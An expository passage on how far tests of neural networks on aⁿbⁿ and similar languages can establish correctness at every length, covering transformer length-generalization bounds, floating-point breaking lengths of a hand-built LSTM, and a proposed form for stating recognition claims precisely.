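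Delétang and colleagues regard success on much longer inputs as strong evidence that a network has learned the right algorithm, but say they cannot strictly claim that it works at every length. Their experiments can show that at least one training run of a given network got a stated share of the output right at lengths from 41 to 500. Such results are useful for comparing networks, and the large gaps between networks are hard to dismiss. Placing a network at a level of the Chomsky hierarchy is a stronger claim, because the hierarchy classifies languages with no limit on length.

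### When does correctness up to some length guarantee the rest?

A tester who knows an upper limit on a machine's size can sometimes prove that the machine is correct on strings of every length. Edward Moore showed that if two automata with m and n states recognise different languages, they disagree on some string shorter than m + n. So the tester only needs to compare the machine with an automaton for the target language on all strings below that length. An LSTM with 2¹⁹² bit patterns has far too many possible states for this to be practical.

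A transformer's memory grows with the input, so Moore's result does not apply directly. Two papers from 2026 examine whether a similar guarantee exists, assuming that a transformer of the same kind can also recognise the target language:

| Class of machine | Can recognise aⁿbⁿ | Length that guarantees the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Automata with m and n states | No | Below m + n |
| Transformers with fixed precision and no information about positions | No | Computable, but exponential in the network's size in the worst case |
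| Transformers with fixed precision outside attention and logarithmic precision inside it, two or more layers | Yes | No computable limit |

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved the negative result in the last row. With logarithmic precision inside attention, these transformers can compare the numbers of different symbols in a string of any length. The proof uses this ability to encode equations:

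1. Any polynomial equation in whole numbers breaks down into a system of simple equations of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z.
2. A string can represent the value of each variable by the number of times a symbol occurs. For 3 · 2 = 6, one such string is xxx zzzyZZZY zzzyZZZY, without the spaces, which contains three x's, two y's and six z's. A two-layer transformer can check this pattern by comparing counts. At each y, for instance, the number of z's minus the number of Z's must equal the number of x's.
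3. For every equation, there is therefore a two-layer transformer that accepts at least one string if and only if the equation has a solution.
4. Suppose we could compute a sufficient test length from the transformer's size. We could then run it on all strings up to that length. If it rejected them all, it would reject every longer string too, so we would know whether the equation had a solution. Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can decide this for every equation.

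For transformers of any given size, testing inputs up to some finite length is still enough, because there are only finitely many such transformers. But this length grows faster than any computable function of the size, so a tester has no general way to compute when to stop. Yang and colleagues note that computable limits exist for one-layer transformers and for some restricted two-layer ones.

Yang and colleagues prove that if precision is fixed inside attention as well, testing strings up to a length exponential in the network's size is enough to tell two networks apart, and that some cases require strings that long. For example, a one-layer transformer with p-bit numbers can recognise the strings that contain at least 2ᵖ a's. It rejects every string shorter than 2ᵖ symbols, just as a network that rejects everything would. With 16 bits, the two networks first differ at 65,536 symbols.

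Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, give an explicit length C for this class. If two transformers agree on every string of up to C symbols, they agree on all strings. One of their two formulas is

C = r · [L₁D₁|F|^(h₁+1) + L₂D₂|F|^(h₂+1)] + 1

|F| is the number of values in the number format, and r is a constant that depends on the format. L is the number of layers, D is the size of each vector, and h is the size of each attention head. Subscript 1 refers to the learned network and subscript 2 to the target. The second formula depends mainly on the number of layers and the size of the alphabet, and the smaller of the two results is enough.

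The proof combines both networks into one automaton that detects any disagreement between them. This automaton never returns to a state it has left, so if the networks can disagree, they do so on some string no longer than the automaton's longest chain of states. C is an upper limit on that chain's length.

Nobody can test every string of up to C symbols, so Henry and colleagues also analyse random samples. They find that longer training strings can help far more than additional short ones. With an alphabet of s symbols, increasing the maximum string length from C to sC reduces the number of strings that their guarantee requires by a factor of at least sᶜ/2. For two symbols and C = 20, doubling the maximum length to 40 reduces it by a factor of more than 500,000. Their experiments with ordinary training showed the same pattern, though not these exact numbers.

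Henry and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are too large to give realistic lengths for networks trained at full precision. The guarantee for random samples also assumes an idealised learner and test strings drawn at random. A low error rate on random strings would be weak evidence about near misses, because few random strings are near misses.

The only class in the table that can recognise aⁿbⁿ has no computable guarantee. A claim that a particular network recognises aⁿbⁿ at every length must therefore rest on an analysis of that network's weights and arithmetic, not on a general rule about test length.

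### A form for claims

A claim about recognition is easier to check if it separates what someone tested from what someone proved or assumed. The table lists seven things to state and fills them in for the golden network, which Lan and colleagues describe as correct "for any n":

| Field | What to state | The golden network |
|---|---|---|
| Language | The exact set of strings | aⁿbⁿ with n ≥ 1 |
| Network | Design, size and origin of the weights | Hand-built LSTM with three cells, plus a three-state control |
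| Arithmetic semantics | Number format, rounding, overflow and order of operations | 32-bit floating point, with ties rounded to the even digit |
| Tested range | Which strings, and the longest used in training or selection | Every aⁿbⁿ with n up to 1,500; no training |
| Breaking length and cause | The first error, and whether someone observed or calculated it | 33,554,433 symbols, calculated; the count stalls at 2²⁴ |
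| Internal evidence | What carries the count, and how we know | The third cell, by construction |
| Idealisation | What would make the claim true at every length | Gates that round to exactly 1 and a count that never rounds |

"The network is correct for any n" can be stated more precisely as: "With 32-bit numbers, this hand-built LSTM recognises aⁿbⁿ on all strings of up to 33,554,432 symbols, then fails because its count stops increasing. It would be correct for every n if its gates rounded to 1 and its count never rounded." The tests cover only n up to 1,500, and the rest of the statement follows from the calculation.

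The claim "LSTMs can perform unbounded counting" combines a theorem with an experiment, so it should be split in two. The theoretical claim is that some LSTM recognises aⁿbⁿ for every n if stored values have a fixed spacing and no largest value. The experimental claim is that a ten-unit LSTM, trained on n up to 100, classified aⁿbⁿ correctly up to n = 256 and then began to accept strings with one b too many, probably because it counted up and down by unequal amounts. Two fields remain incomplete because Weiss and colleagues do not specify the rounding rules, and they plot the cell values but do not intervene on them.

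The theorem that "finite-precision networks recognise only regular languages" applies to fewer networks than this wording suggests. A more accurate statement is that a recurrent network recognises a regular language if it stores a fixed number of values in a fixed number of bits each, updates them by a fixed function, reads the input once and has no other memory. The proof covers inputs of every length, so there is no tested range or breaking length to report. It assumes ideal hardware that runs for as long as the input lasts and never makes a random error. Transformers need a separate statement, because a suitable position encoding can let even a fixed-precision transformer recognise a non-regular language.

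### Is this pedantic?

One could object that readers know computers are finite and supply the qualification themselves, so repeating it in every sentence of a paper would be tedious. Textbooks say that a sorting algorithm sorts any list, without mentioning that a long enough list would not fit in memory.

The objection is right for some claims. If the golden network stored its count in 64 bits, it would first fail at about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ symbols, and mentioning the number format once would be enough. The comparison with sorting also works for a network whose weights someone has analysed, because we then know that its method is correct and that it fails only when it runs out of memory.

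The trained LSTMs in the experiments, however, fail at n = 73 or n = 256, far below any limit set by their number format, so a reader who assumes they count "until memory runs out" will expect them to count millions of symbols further than they do. A claim must also state the arithmetic used, because the same golden weights fail at 513 symbols in bfloat16 and at more than 33 million in 32-bit numbers, and software may choose between these formats without the user's knowledge.

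Researchers have also misread each other because qualifications were missing. For example, a 2026 paper cites Weiss and colleagues for the view that finite precision makes recurrent networks finite-state, but their claim about LSTMs concerns a different kind of arithmetic. A sentence about the number format would have made this clear.

The full form of the claim belongs in the methods section. In an abstract, "counts to n = 256 after training to n = 100" is about as short as "performs unbounded counting", and a reader can test it.
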